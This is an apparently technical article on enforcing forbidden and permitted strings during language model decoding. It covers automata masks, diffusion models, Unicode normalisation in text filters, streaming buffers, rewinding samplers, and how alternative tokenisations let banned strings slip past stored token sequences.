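The guarantee covers only the model's output. In an autocomplete tool, a user could type "ban" and the model could add "ana", completing the forbidden string "banana". To cover the joined text, the program must feed the user's text to the automaton before generation starts. The bad-words code in vLLM 0.14.0 checks only generated tokens, so it would miss a match that began in the prompt.

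The mask also doesn't act until the last character of a forbidden string. If "banana" is forbidden, the model can still write "banan", the Swedish word for the fruit. This delay matters more for secrets. If a pattern forbids any nine-digit identity number, the mask blocks the ninth digit only after the first eight have appeared, so a reader has just ten numbers left to try. An operator can make the mask act sooner by forbidding a shorter pattern, but forbidding any five digits in a row would also block American postcodes.

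### When the mask leaves no token

A blocklist alone can never mask every token, because the end-of-sequence token adds no letters and so cannot complete a forbidden string. But a second rule can mask that token. For example, vLLM lets a user set a minimum number of tokens before a reply may end. Suppose an operator of the toy model sets a minimum of ten and forbids "aa", "ab", "an" and "as". If the text ends in "a" before reaching that minimum, every possible next letter completes a forbidden string. The blocklist then masks all nine ordinary tokens, the minimum length masks the end-of-sequence token, and no token is left to choose.

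A program can find such dead ends before generation by working backwards. It marks every state that has no permitted continuation, then every state that leads only to marked ones, and repeats until it finds no more. It then treats the marked states as forbidden. In this example it would mark the state "a" and so remove the letter, leaving the model with b, n and s. This over-blocks slightly, since an "a" at the end of a long enough reply would be harmless.

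An allowlist can also clash with a blocklist. Suppose the permitted strings are "banana" and "nab", and the forbidden string is "ana". If the model starts with "ban", the trie then allows only "ana", which the blocklist masks. The program can simply check every permitted string against the blocklist beforehand and leave "banana" out of the trie. An open-ended format has no finite list to check, so the program has to combine the format's automaton with the blocklist's and remove the dead ends from the result.

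### Many patterns at once

Combining plain strings into one automaton takes few states, because each letter on the list adds at most one. Operators often want to forbid patterns too, such as every email address or card number, which are usually written as regular expressions. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) notes that regular expressions and finite automata describe exactly the same sets of strings, and that search tools such as grep convert the expressions into automata.

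The automata described so far are deterministic, meaning that each symbol leads from a state to at most one next state, so a program tracks only one current state. In a nondeterministic automaton, or NFA, several edges with the same symbol may leave one state. An NFA accepts a text if at least one path for that text ends in a final state, which marks a complete match. According to Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, the number of states an NFA needs grows only in proportion to the length of the regular expression.

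A deterministic automaton can be far larger than an NFA for the same pattern. For the pattern "b, then any nine letters, then b", an NFA needs 12 states: a start state, ten that count the letters since a particular b, and a final state. A deterministic automaton must track which of the last ten letters were b, since each b may have begun a match. That gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and every extra letter in the gap doubles the number.

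The same growth occurs in practical constraints. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) describes a function with inputs x1 to xn and y1 to yn, where a call is valid only if it includes both xi and yi for at least one i. As n increases, the NFA grows linearly and the smallest deterministic automaton grows exponentially. The paper also uses NFAs for rules about database queries, where attempts to build a deterministic automaton could run out of memory.

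Merging separate patterns into one deterministic automaton can also multiply the number of states, because the merged automaton may need one for every combination of the individual patterns' states. Ten patterns with 12 states each could produce up to 12¹⁰ states, or about 62 billion.

*NCO* (Jin and Han, 2026), a plug-in for forbidden strings and patterns from a laboratory at Yonsei University, avoids this growth by matching patterns while the model is writing instead of building the merged automaton beforehand. For the ten patterns, a program that runs the ten automata side by side stores 120 states and keeps track of ten current ones. It masks a token if the token would produce a match in any of the ten. An NFA doesn't need to be converted either. The program keeps the set of states that the NFA could be in, which takes 12 yes-or-no marks for the pattern with two b's, and updates the set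 at each letter. Each step takes more work, however, because the program can no longer look up one stored mask for the whole list.

*Constrained Decoding for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* also matches patterns during generation. It searches a rolling window of recent text for email addresses, US Social Security numbers, IP addresses and credit card numbers, and masks tokens based on the matches. Unlike an automaton, whose state can track a match of any length, a window can reveal only matches that fit inside it.

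### Diffusion language models

All these methods assume the model writes from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts with a row of blanks and predicts a token for every position at once. It keeps some of the predictions, blanks the rest again, and repeats until every position has a token.

Masking each position separately does not work when the model picks tokens for several positions independently. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a rule that allows only valid numbers. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so the mask must allow a full stop in either position, but the model can then produce "..". Similarly, if "banana" is forbidden, the mask may allow "ban" in one position and "ana" in the next, and the model can pick both.

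Dang and Ermon's method uses the automaton to pick all the tokens jointly. Suppose there are two blanks and the forbidden string is "banana". For the first blank, the model gives "ban" a probability of 0.6 and "na" 0.4. For the second, it gives "ana" and "b" 0.5 each.

1. Working backwards, the program finds the probability that the second token will keep the text clean. It is 0.5 after "ban" and 1 after "na".
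2. It multiplies these into the probabilities for the first position, which gives 0.3 for "ban" and 0.4 for "na". Scaled up to add to one, they become 3/7 and 4/7.
3. It picks the first token with these probabilities, and then picks the second from the tokens that the automaton allows after it.

The possible results are "banb", with probability 3/7, and "naana" and "nab", with probability 2/7 each. These are the model's own probabilities for the three permitted texts, scaled up by the same factor. An earlier method, DINGO, finds only the most probable permitted text, while Dang and Ermon's method can also draw texts at random.

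Going through the positions one at a time would be slow, because the model repeats the procedure for every round of predictions. Dang and Ermon therefore pick the automaton's state at the middle of the text first. Once that state is fixed, the two halves no longer affect each other, and the program can split both in parallel. For a text of 256 positions, eight halvings replace 256 steps. Every full draft satisfies the rule, so the finished text does too. The probabilities are exact within each round of predictions but not for the whole process, where exact probabilities would require too much computation.

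This method's automaton must read tokens, so a program first has to convert it from one that reads letters. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) stresses that the converted automaton must accept every tokenisation of each permitted string, because otherwise it would miss some of the probability assigned to those strings. The table for "banana" is part of such a conversion, and each entry gives the state that a whole token leads to.

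On BFCL-Live, a test of whether models call software functions correctly, the method raised Dream-7B's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5% when the program always took the most probable text. With random sampling, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 69.0%. The method added less than 5% to the running time. The rules in this test prescribed a format and did not forbid strings, but the same guarantee holds for any rule that an automaton can express.

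Large patterns are harder to handle here than in left-to-right generation. Dang and Ermon's method accepts an NFA but weights each text by its number of accepting paths, so texts with many paths appear too often. An exact method would have to count the distinct texts that an NFA accepts, which Sun and Meel note is #P-complete and so has no known fast solution. Blocklists add a further difficulty, because an NFA accepts a text if any path succeeds, but a text is clean only if every path through the forbidden pattern's NFA fails. Building an automaton for the clean texts therefore generally requires the deterministic version, which can have many more states.

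Some rules need a huge automaton of either kind. *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains* (2026) proves this for the rule that the second half of a text must repeat the first. With an alphabet of four letters and halves of k letters, any automaton needs at least 4ᵏ states, which is more than a million for halves of ten letters. If an automaton had fewer, two different first halves would lead to the same state, and it would accept the first half of one text followed by the second half of the other. For diffusion models, the paper instead proposes a graph of small conditions between positions, which can express this rule as k requirements that two letters match.

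## Checking the decoded text against a blocklist

To enforce a blocklist, a decoded-text filter works in four steps:

1. Join the tokens into text.
2. Normalise the text, which means rewriting different forms of the same character in one standard form.
3. Search the result for every listed string.
4. If there is a match, refuse the reply, generate a new one, or rewind to the start of the match.

Joining the tokens removes their boundaries, so one search for "banana" covers both [ban, ana] and [b, an, ana]. The search can use an Aho-Corasick automaton or, if the list is too long for that, a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses an entry but occasionally gives a false match. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) fitted the repeated ten-token sequences of an 800-gigabyte training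 set into a 1.6-gigabyte Bloom filter.

In late 2024, ChatGPT users came across a text filter that ended the chat with the message "I'm unable to produce a response" whenever a reply was about to include the name David Mayer, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. The filter was outside the model, since it did not affect OpenAI's service for developers, as Willison (2024) noted in *3rd December 2024*. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, as quoted in Inquirer's *ChatGPT down worldwide, in time for Apple Intelligence upgrade*. The company fixed that entry, but several other names still ended the chat, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor about whom ChatGPT had made false statements.

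### Normalising the text

Computers store characters as numbers under the Unicode standard, and two texts that look the same can consist of different numbers. The web standards organisation W3C's guide *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2021) describes the main variations. Suppose the blocklist contains "crème brûlée" and the model writes it in capitals, with the first accent as a separate character, a line break between the words, and a soft hyphen, which is an invisible character that marks where a word may break.

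| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| None | CRE + accent + ME + line break + BRÛ + soft hyphen + LÉE |
| Compose accents | CRÈME + line break + BRÛ + soft hyphen + LÉE |
| Fold case | crème + line break + brû + soft hyphen + lée |
| Unify white space | crème brû + soft hyphen + lée |
| Remove invisible characters | crème brûlée |

The program has to normalize the blocklist in the same way as the decoded text. If it lowercases only the text, an entry with a capital letter will never match. Each normalization step can also make two different texts identical, which adds false matches.

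Normalizing accents has the fewest drawbacks. Unicode can represent è as one character or as an e followed by a combining accent, and it defines the two as equivalent. The normalization form NFC uses the single character where one exists, while NFD always uses the decomposed version. A filter can use either, and neither changes ASCII text, which consists of the unaccented characters on an English keyboard.

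The stronger forms NFKC and NFKD also replace characters that differ in appearance from their ordinary equivalents, such as the full-width Latin letters in some Japanese text. The filter then catches "ｂａｎａｎａ". However, these forms also turn 2⁵, which equals 32, into 25, so a ban on the number 25 would block it. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns against applying them blindly to arbitrary text.

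Case folding makes "Banana" match "banana", but it also makes "Polish" match "polish". Unicode's full case folding turns the German ß into "ss", so "Maße" (dimensions) matches "Masse" (mass). Turkish has both a dotted i and a dotless ı, and the capital of the dotless ı is I. Unicode's default folding turns every I into a dotted i. A ban on "ilik" (marrow) therefore blocks "ILIK" (lukewarm in capitals), while a ban on "ILIK" misses the same word in lower case, "ılık". Folding can also undo earlier normalisation, and the stronger normalisation forms, NFKC and NFKD, can produce new capitals, for example by turning the symbol ™ into "TM". According to W3C, a filter that uses either of these forms has to fold and normalise twice.

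Some filters also remove accents to catch blocked words written without them. In Spanish, this turns "año" (year) into "ano" (anus), a likely entry on a list of vulgar words.

The mildest way to normalize white space is to replace every run of spaces, tabs and line breaks with one space. This rarely causes false matches, though "ice" at the end of one list item and "cream" at the start of the next become "ice cream". Deleting all white space would catch "b a n a n a", but it would also turn "ban an advert" into "bananadvert", which contains "banana".

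Removing invisible characters can erase the difference between two words in Persian. The words for "alone" and "bodies" differ only by a zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character that keeps two letters from joining, so a filter that removes it cannot ban one word without banning the other. Removal seems harmless in English, where invisible characters mostly control line breaks.

Some texts that look the same still differ after all these steps. For example, no Unicode normalisation form turns the Cyrillic а into the Latin a or decodes escape codes.

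W3C's *String Searching* (2026), a draft guide to features such as a browser's Find command, recommends ignoring case by default, and also ignoring accents when the search term has none. A person using Find can skip a false match, but a filter discards the reply, so its operator has reason to ignore fewer such differences.

### Substrings and whole words

A substring search finds a listed string even inside a longer word, so a blocklist containing "nab" also blocks "enable" and "cannabis". In April 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped residents of Scunthorpe, England, from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Engineers call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem.

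A whole-word search accepts a match only if no letter comes directly before or after it. This stops the filter from blocking "enable" and "Scunthorpe", but a ban on "banana" no longer covers "bananas", so the operator has to list every ending. The result also depends on what the program treats as part of a word. Many search tools count the underscore as a word character and would miss "banana" in "banana_split". Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so the program first has to work out where each word ends, and any mistakes carry over to the filter. An operator can instead keep the substring search and add a list of exceptions such as "enable", but then has to maintain that list too.

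### Holding back streamed text

Most chat services stream a reply, displaying each piece as the model writes it. A filter can check every piece before display, so the user never sees a complete blocklisted string. But the user may already have seen all of it except the last character, and can easily guess "banana" from "banan".

To prevent this, the filter holds back the last L − 1 characters of the text, where L is the length of the longest entry. If a listed string is still incomplete, at most L − 1 of its characters have arrived, and they are at the end of the text, so none of them are released. Holding back one fewer character is not enough. If "banana" is the longest entry and the text ends in "banan", a four-character buffer would already have released the "b".

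The streaming code in vLLM follows this rule for stop strings, which a user sets to end a reply. After each update, it searches only the new text and the L − 1 characters before it, where L is the length of the stop string. When the reply ends, the code releases any text left in the buffer.

A fixed buffer delays all text, including text that could not be part of a match. *llm-tokenizer 1.4.0*, a library on Docs.rs that finds stop strings with an Aho-Corasick automaton, also sets its buffer's maximum size by the longest entry. Related code on Docs.rs checks whether the end of the buffer could be the start of a listed string. A filter can use this check to hold back only that ending. The automaton's state already gives the number of characters to hold back, because it represents the longest such ending. The table shows what a user sees as the toy model writes "nasbanana" with "banana" on the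 blocklist.

| Text so far | No buffer | Fixed buffer of five | Only a possible match held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| na | na | (nothing) | na |
| nas | nas | (nothing) | nas |
| nasban | nasban | n | nas |
| nasbanana | nasban, then stop | nas, then stop | nas, then stop |

Reusing vLLM's stop strings as a blocklist would leave two gaps. If the user sets a minimum length for the reply, the code never reports a string that ends before that minimum. The code also checks the entries in list order and cuts the text at the first one that matches, even if another entry appears earlier in the text. With "s" and "n" on the list in that order, the toy token "anas" is cut to "ana", which still contains "n".

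Normalisation can increase the number of characters the filter must hold back. Suppose the list contains "pâté", which has four composed characters, and the model has written "pâte". A buffer of three releases the "p". If the next character is a combining acute accent, the e becomes é and completes the match after the "p" has already been released. The Unicode Consortium points out that joining two normalised strings does not always give a normalised string. The filter should therefore treat the last letter as incomplete until the next letter arrives, and hold back L − 1 characters before it. A whole-word search also needs one more character, because "banana" might still become "bananas".

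Some services let the customer give up this protection for speed. Microsoft's *content streaming* documentation describes a default mode that checks each chunk of text before returning it, and an asynchronous mode that returns tokens immediately while the filter checks them in parallel. In the asynchronous mode, a user can read forbidden text before the filter flags it.

### Refusing, editing and regenerating

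Refusal requires no extra computation, but the user loses the whole reply over one string. Deleting only the match keeps the rest, but the text on either side can join to form a new match. For example, deleting "banana" from "banbananaana" leaves "banana", so the program has to search again. Replacing the match with asterisks avoids this, but the surrounding sentence may still reveal the word.

The other choice is to generate a new reply and check that one. Suppose a share p of the model's replies contains a listed string and each attempt is independent. The first clean reply arrives on attempt k with probability pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p), and the average number of attempts is 1/(1 − p).

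| Share with a listed string | Average attempts | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90% |

If each attempt has probability p = 0.99 of containing blocked text, an operator who wants a clean reply 99% of the time must allow 459 attempts. If the program always picks the most probable token, every attempt gives the same text, so regenerating never helps. Ippolito and colleagues call this method retroactive censoring, and note that it effectively prevents any output when the model assigns too high a probability to a forbidden text.

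The value of p rises quickly with the length of the reply. If each sentence has an independent 5% chance of containing a listed string, a reply of 20 sentences needs 2.8 attempts on average and one of 100 sentences needs 169. Those 169 attempts total about 16,900 sentences, or 3,360 if the program abandons each attempt at the first sentence with a match. Redoing only the sentences that contain a match would take about 105 sentences in total.

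### Rewinding to the start of the match

A rewinding sampler keeps the text before the match and rewrites from there. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, built one to remove phrases that language models overuse, such as "voice barely above a whisper". Their sampler works as follows:

1. Store each token together with the model's probabilities at that position.
2. Search the text for listed strings and patterns as it grows.
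3. After a match, go back to the token where the match began and delete everything from there on.
4. Multiply that token's stored probability by 10⁻¹⁰ˢ, where s is a strength between 0 and 1, and draw again.

At full strength the factor is one ten-billionth, which in practice masks the token. If the toy model writes [ban, ana], the sampler returns to the position before "ban" and removes that token there. The model may then write [b, an, ana], in which case the sampler rewinds again and removes "b" too. Removing "ban" also rules out the harmless word "bans" at this position, though the model could have written it on its first attempt.

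Lower strengths allow a listed word when it has no good substitute. Paech and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the list. The model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. A strength of 0.2 reduces the probability of "Tapestry" to 0.0099. The sampler also discards any token less than a tenth as probable as the leading one, which removes "Mural", so it picks "Tapestry" again and ignores this match from then on to avoid an endless loop. This soft ban is unsound by design, because it deliberately lets some listed phrases through. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed listed phrases from 90% of ordinary writing but allowed them when the prompt required them.

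With a full ban, the sampler removed every listed pattern from Gemma 3 12B's creative writing, on lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 entries. GPT-5 rated the quality of this writing slightly higher than the unfiltered model's, which scored 67.8 out of 100. Masking the first token of every entry throughout the reply lowered the score to 28 on the longest list. That comparison shows only that single-token bans block too much, since Paech and colleagues did not compare their sampler with a character-level mask.

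The sampler reduced tokens generated per second by 69% with 1,000 blocklist entries and by 96% with 8,000, so the same text took about 3 and 25 times as long. Part of the delay came from the implementation, which requested text in chunks and searched each chunk only once it was complete. To avoid the delay, Paech and colleagues also trained the model on the sampler's corrections. This removed 83% to 92% of the listed patterns from Gemma's writing, but unlike a filter, training does not guarantee that none will appear.

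*Don't Say It!* tested rewinding on 194 Taboo cards. The program waited for each complete word, compared its stem with the forbidden stems, and went back to the word's first token if it found a match. Gemma 3 4B followed the rules on 96.4% of cards with rewinding, 98.5% with a fixed mask, and 91.2% with instructions alone. Under both constraints, most failures came from the model writing the answer itself, which neither constraint blocked. The small difference between them therefore does not show that rewinding missed forbidden words.

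### The same strings as a character-level mask

Given the same list and normalisation, the filter and a character-level mask forbid exactly the same texts. The filter rejects a text if its normalised form contains a listed string. The mask runs its automaton over the same normalised form and blocks the token that would complete the first match. If a text contains no match, the mask allows all its tokens and the filter accepts it.

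Masking tokens and filtering the finished text can give different results when a match depends on the next character. Under a whole-word ban on "banana", the mask must allow the word because "bananas" is permitted. It then blocks the end-of-sequence token and every token that does not begin with a letter. If a token limit cuts the reply off right after "banana", the forbidden word remains, but a filter on the finished text catches it.

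The two methods differ in when they act, what they cost and what the user gets in place of the blocked text.

| Method | When it acts | Extra model computation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Before the match is complete | None | The start of the match stays, with another ending |
| Refusal | After the match | None | An error message |
| Regeneration | After the match | 1/(1 − p) replies on average, instead of one | A new reply |
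| Rewinding | After the match | Everything from the start of the match again | The same text up to the match, then another wording |

A sampler could also rewind by only one token and draw again until the text contains no blocked string. Ippolito and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to setting the forbidden token's probability to zero beforehand, so it gives the same results as the mask but takes longer.

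Rewinding further can produce better text than masking the next token. If "banana" is blocked and the model has already written "banan", the mask can only change the ending, which leaves a misspelt fragment, while a rewinding sampler can replace the whole word. The mask also leaves the first eight digits of a blocked nine-digit identity number in the reply. A filter that holds back the latest eight characters, and refuses or rewinds when it finds a match, shows none of those digits.

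## One string, many token sequences

A vocabulary usually offers several ways to split the same string into tokens. The split does not affect a text filter, which joins the tokens before it searches, but a program that stores token sequences has to account for it. Alternative splits do little harm to an allowlist, but they let a model write a forbidden string as a token sequence that the blocklist does not contain.

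### Sixteen ways to spell "banana"

The toy tokeniser has nine tokens: a, b, n, s, an, ban, ana, na and anas. We can count the sequences that spell "banana" by building the word one letter at a time and listing the tokens that could come last at each step. For example, "bana" can end in "a", "na" or "ana". Removing that token leaves "ban", "ba" or "b", so the count for "bana" is the sum of their counts.

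| Text | Possible last tokens | Number of sequences |
|---|---|---|
| b | b | 1 |
| ba | a | 1 |
| ban | n, an, ban | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| bana | a, na, ana | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 |
| banan | n, an | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| banana | a, na, ana | 8 + 5 + 3 = 16 |

Of the sixteen sequences, only [ban, ana] is canonical. Three others also begin with the token "ban": [ban, an, a], [ban, a, na] and [ban, a, n, a]. The remaining twelve begin with the token "b" and range from [b, an, ana] to six single letters.

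Each further "na" triples the count, to 48 for "bananana" and 144 for "banananana". With a real vocabulary, even "Hello, world" has hundreds of tokenisations, according to Vieira and colleagues. The canonical tokenisation is the most probable one for that string, but not for every string. Another of their examples is a passage about an English actor, which has unusual spacing around the punctuation. GPT-2 assigns its canonical tokenisation only 2.7% of the passage's total probability, and at least three other tokenisations are more probable.

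### What a stored sequence covers

Suppose an allowlist contains only "banana", and its trie stores only [ban, ana]. At the root, the mask removes "b", which rules out twelve of the sixteen token sequences that spell "banana". After "ban", it allows only "ana", which rules out three more. No listed string is lost, because the model can still write "banana" as [ban, ana]. The constraint also stays sound, because the model cannot write anything else.

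Now suppose a blocklist stores the same sequence. The mask only removes "ana" after "ban", so the model can still spell "banana" in any of the other fifteen ways. A blocklist permits any token sequence it omits, whereas an allowlist forbids it.

Storing all sixteen sequences would still not be enough, because a token can start inside the forbidden string and run past its end. The canonical tokenisation of "bananas" is [ban, anas], which contains none of the sixteen. A complete list for the toy tokeniser needs another 27 sequences whose last token runs past the word, making 43 in total. Listing every sequence soon becomes impractical, because real vocabularies also have tokens that start before the forbidden string, such as those with a leading space, and longer entries have far more tokenisations.

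### How often models leave the canonical form

A blocklist that stores only canonical sequences would be less of a problem if models almost never wrote any others. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, measured how often models write non-canonical sequences. Their concern was cost, since most AI services charge by the token. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-7B twice translated a sentence about a Brazilian river into the same German text, but used 26 tokens one time and 28 the other because it split "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" differently.

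The team wrote 100 prompts for each task and language and ran each prompt 100 times, changing only the random seed. The tasks were translating short Wikipedia texts from English, correcting typos and rephrasing a text. The team also used MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were not canonical, first for Llama-3.1-8B and then for Qwen2.5-7B.

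| Language | Translation | Typo correction | Rephrasing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 5.5 / 8.6 | 0.2 / 0.7 | 4.2 / 0.7 |
| French | 3.5 / 8.6 | 11.8 / 18.4 | 2.2 / 3.7 | 13.0 / 0.6 |
| Spanish | – | – | – | 14.1 / 5.2 |
| Portuguese | 3.9 / 10.0 | 11.9 / 16.8 | 2.2 / 3.0 | – |
| German | 6.1 / 17.6 | 10.4 / 19.0 | 5.7 / 4.9 | 22.3 / 29.4 |
| Swahili | 18.6 / 37.2 | 17.4 / 19.4 | 10.3 / 18.0 | 32.7 / 42.5 |
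| Turkish | 27.6 / 44.4 | 26.8 / 33.4 | 17.0 / 17.0 | – |

An operator who tested a blocklist only on ordinary English prose would rarely see the problem, but in Turkish would find non-canonical tokens in a sixth to almost half of the outputs. The English rates are higher for typo correction than for rephrasing, probably because the random typos in the prompts break words into unusual tokens. All these languages use the Latin alphabet. Chatzi and colleagues left out most other scripts because tokens in those scripts often hold no more than one character, which leaves few alternative ways to split a text.

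Commercial models are harder to measure because several services return only the text and its token count. An observer can then detect a non-canonical output only if its token count differs from that of the canonical tokenization, so the measured rates are lower bounds. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was below 1%. With GPT-5 mini, at least 7% of the Turkish and Swahili prompts produced the same text with different token counts. All the models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

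A non-canonical split also tends to repeat. When GPT-4o mini translated longer texts into German and split a word non-canonically, it split every later occurrence the same way in 88% of cases. A blocklist that misses a word once is therefore likely to miss it in the rest of the reply.

Let Z be the share of a model's texts that are entirely canonical. Discarding the others multiplies the probability of each remaining text by 1/Z, a gain of log₂(1/Z) bits. Vieira and colleagues report this gain for six models writing freely, without a task. For GPT-2 medium it was about 2 bits, so only about a quarter of its texts were canonical.

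| Model | Gain in bits | Share of canonical texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.9 | 27% |
| GPT-2 medium | 1.9 to 2.0 | 25% to 27% |
| GPT-2 large | 1.2 | 44% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 1.5 | 35% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.8 to 0.9 | 54% to 57% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.4 | 38% |

These shares are low partly because a single non-canonical split anywhere makes the whole text non-canonical. GPT-2's texts were also long, and its share would have been even lower if Vieira and colleagues had not capped them at 1,024 tokens. Many of the non-canonical splits were in ordinary words. For example, GPT-2 small sometimes wrote " normalized" as [ normal, ized] and " wrongful" as [ wrong, ful], but the tokeniser encodes both words differently.

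### How a ban makes other spellings more likely

In all these measurements the models were free to use the canonical form. A ban on a stored sequence removes that form exactly where the model was about to use it, and the mask then scales up the alternatives. Suppose the toy model has written "ban" and assigns these probabilities to the next token:

| Next token | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
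| ana | 0.90 | 0 |
| s | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| end-of-sequence | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| an | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The ban makes "an" ten times as likely. After [ban, an], the text reads "banan", and the most natural next token is "a".

In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) used stored sequences in an English-to-Czech translation system. In one experiment, they banned the main words of the system's first translation to get a paraphrase. In another, they banned the words that were absent from a human reference translation to get a better translation. During beam search, a filter dropped any partial translation as soon as it completed a banned sequence.

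| Method | Banned words left in paraphrases | Banned words left in improved translations |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on whole sequences | 9% | 5% |
| Filter on every token of a banned word | 7% | 3% |
| Training, with no filter | 12% | 8% |

These results are for the strictest setting of each method. In the third method, the team added the banned words to the end of the source sentence and trained the model to avoid them. The model can still write a banned word in any form, because nothing removes tokens from its choices.

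Different tokenisations may not explain all the words that got past the two filters. The count ignores capitalisation, so "Banana" counts as a leak when the filter was told to stop "banana". But one of Jon and colleagues' examples shows how easily a stored sequence can fail. They store "decoding" as two tokens, the first of which includes the space before the word. If the model writes an opening quotation mark or bracket directly before "decoding", there is no space, so it has to start the word with a different token and the stored sequence does not match.

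### Forcing the model to use canonical tokens

If non-canonical tokenisations cause the leaks, an obvious remedy is to forbid them. Chatzi et al. and Vieira et al. independently developed a method for this, which Chatzi et al. call canonical generation. At every step, the mask removes each token that would make the output non-canonical.

This works one token at a time because, as Chatzi and colleagues prove, a non-canonical sequence stays non-canonical whatever comes after it. Take [b, an], which spells "ban". If a canonical sequence began with these two tokens, the tokeniser would have made no merge across the boundary after "an". It would then have treated the letters b, a and n just as it does on their own, and merged them into the single token "ban". So no canonical sequence can begin with [b, an]. The program can therefore reject a token as soon as it makes the sequence non-canonical,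 and it always has a valid next step, because it can end the text whenever the sequence so far is canonical.

The check takes little computation. Vieira and colleagues prove that, under byte-pair encoding, a sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens is canonical, so the program needs to look only at the last token and the proposed one. It rejects "an" after "b", because the tokeniser encodes "ban" as one token, but accepts "ana" after "ban", because "banana" encodes to [ban, ana].

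Chatzi and colleagues also avoid testing the whole vocabulary. They add a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability, then rank the tokens by the result. Picking the top token would be the same as an ordinary random draw. Their program instead tests the tokens in ranked order and picks the first one that passes the check. If the canonical tokens have a combined probability of 0.99, it needs fewer than 1/0.99 (about 1.01) tests on average.

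To measure the effect on quality and speed, they took outputs that had become non-canonical and generated new endings with and without the mask. In German, quality scores (out of 1) fell by at most 0.02, and each token took at most 3 milliseconds longer. The largest drop was in Portuguese typo correction, where Llama's score fell from 0.81 to 0.72.

Real tokenisers complicate this because they split text into chunks before merging anything. GPT-2's tokeniser encodes two line breaks at the end of a text as one token, but as two tokens if a letter follows. The two-token sequence is therefore non-canonical until the letter is added, so a strict check would block a sequence that the tokeniser itself could have produced. The proof by Chatzi and colleagues covers chunked text only if the chunking rule has no such exceptions. Vieira and colleagues handle these exceptions with a list of token pairs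 that their check must allow.

Even perfect canonical generation does not fix the blocklist. It guarantees that the model writes "banana" as [ban, ana] when the text ends there, but the next letters can change the split. The toy tokeniser encodes "bananas" as [ban, anas] and "bananan" as [ban, an, an], and neither contains the banned sequence [ban, ana]. The ban stops the other six of the eight seven-letter strings that contain "banana". Canonical generation makes the ban worse for "bananas", because the model always writes [ban, anas] and never [ban, ana, s], which the ban would stop.

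### A transducer that spells every token

This problem can be fixed by applying the ban to letters and having the program work out how it applies to each token. The letter-by-letter mask described earlier does this for a blocklist. A general construction from automata theory converts any automaton that reads letters into one that reads tokens.

The construction uses a transducer, an automaton that writes output as it reads. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, by a team at Google DeepMind, builds one that reads tokens and writes their letters. It has a central state, the root, and one loop for each token. For "ban", the loop has three steps:

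1. Read nothing and write "b".
2. Read nothing and write "a".
3. Read the token "ban", write "n" and return to the root.

Every loop starts and ends at the root, so any token can follow any other. The transducer outputs "banana" for [ban, ana] and for each of the other fifteen sequences.

The next step, composition, feeds the transducer's letters into the letter automaton and treats the two as a single machine. The blocklist automaton for "banana" has six permitted states. With nine tokens, the combined machine could have 54 edges, one for each pair of state and token. Seven of them would complete "banana", so the construction removes them, leaving 47. At each state, the mask then removes any token whose edge is missing.

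| Token sequence | States on the way | Token without an edge |
|---|---|---|
| ban, ana | ban | ana |
| b, an, ana | b, ban | ana |
| b, ana, na | b, bana | na |
| b, a, n, a, n, a | b, ba, ban, bana, banan | a |
| ban, anas | ban | anas |
| ban, an, an | ban, banan | an |

The seven missing edges have the same effect as the 43 stored sequences, because many sequences lead to the same state and the machine has to record only which tokens may not follow that state.

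Cognetta and Okazaki build the transducer in the opposite direction, so that it reads letters and writes tokens. They compose it with the letter automaton and then discard the letters, which leaves an automaton for the same set of token sequences. They also prove that if the letter automaton is deterministic, the result is too, once the program has removed the steps that write no token. This is because each token has only one spelling, so it leads from a given state to only one other state. The program can therefore skip the separate step of making the automaton deterministic, which can take exponential time.

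The DeepMind team tested their version on five kinds of constraint, using the Gemma model's vocabulary. Preparing each constraint took from hundreds of microseconds to a few milliseconds, compared with a few seconds to tens of seconds for Outlines, an earlier program for the same job. The team attributes most of the difference to OpenFst, a well-optimised library for automata, which they could use because they had stated the whole problem in terms of automata.

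A blocklist produces a larger machine than an allowlist, because almost every token is allowed in almost every state. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* describes the same difficulty with wildcards, patterns that match nearly any character, and solves it by replacing thousands of edges with one edge that refers to a stored mask.

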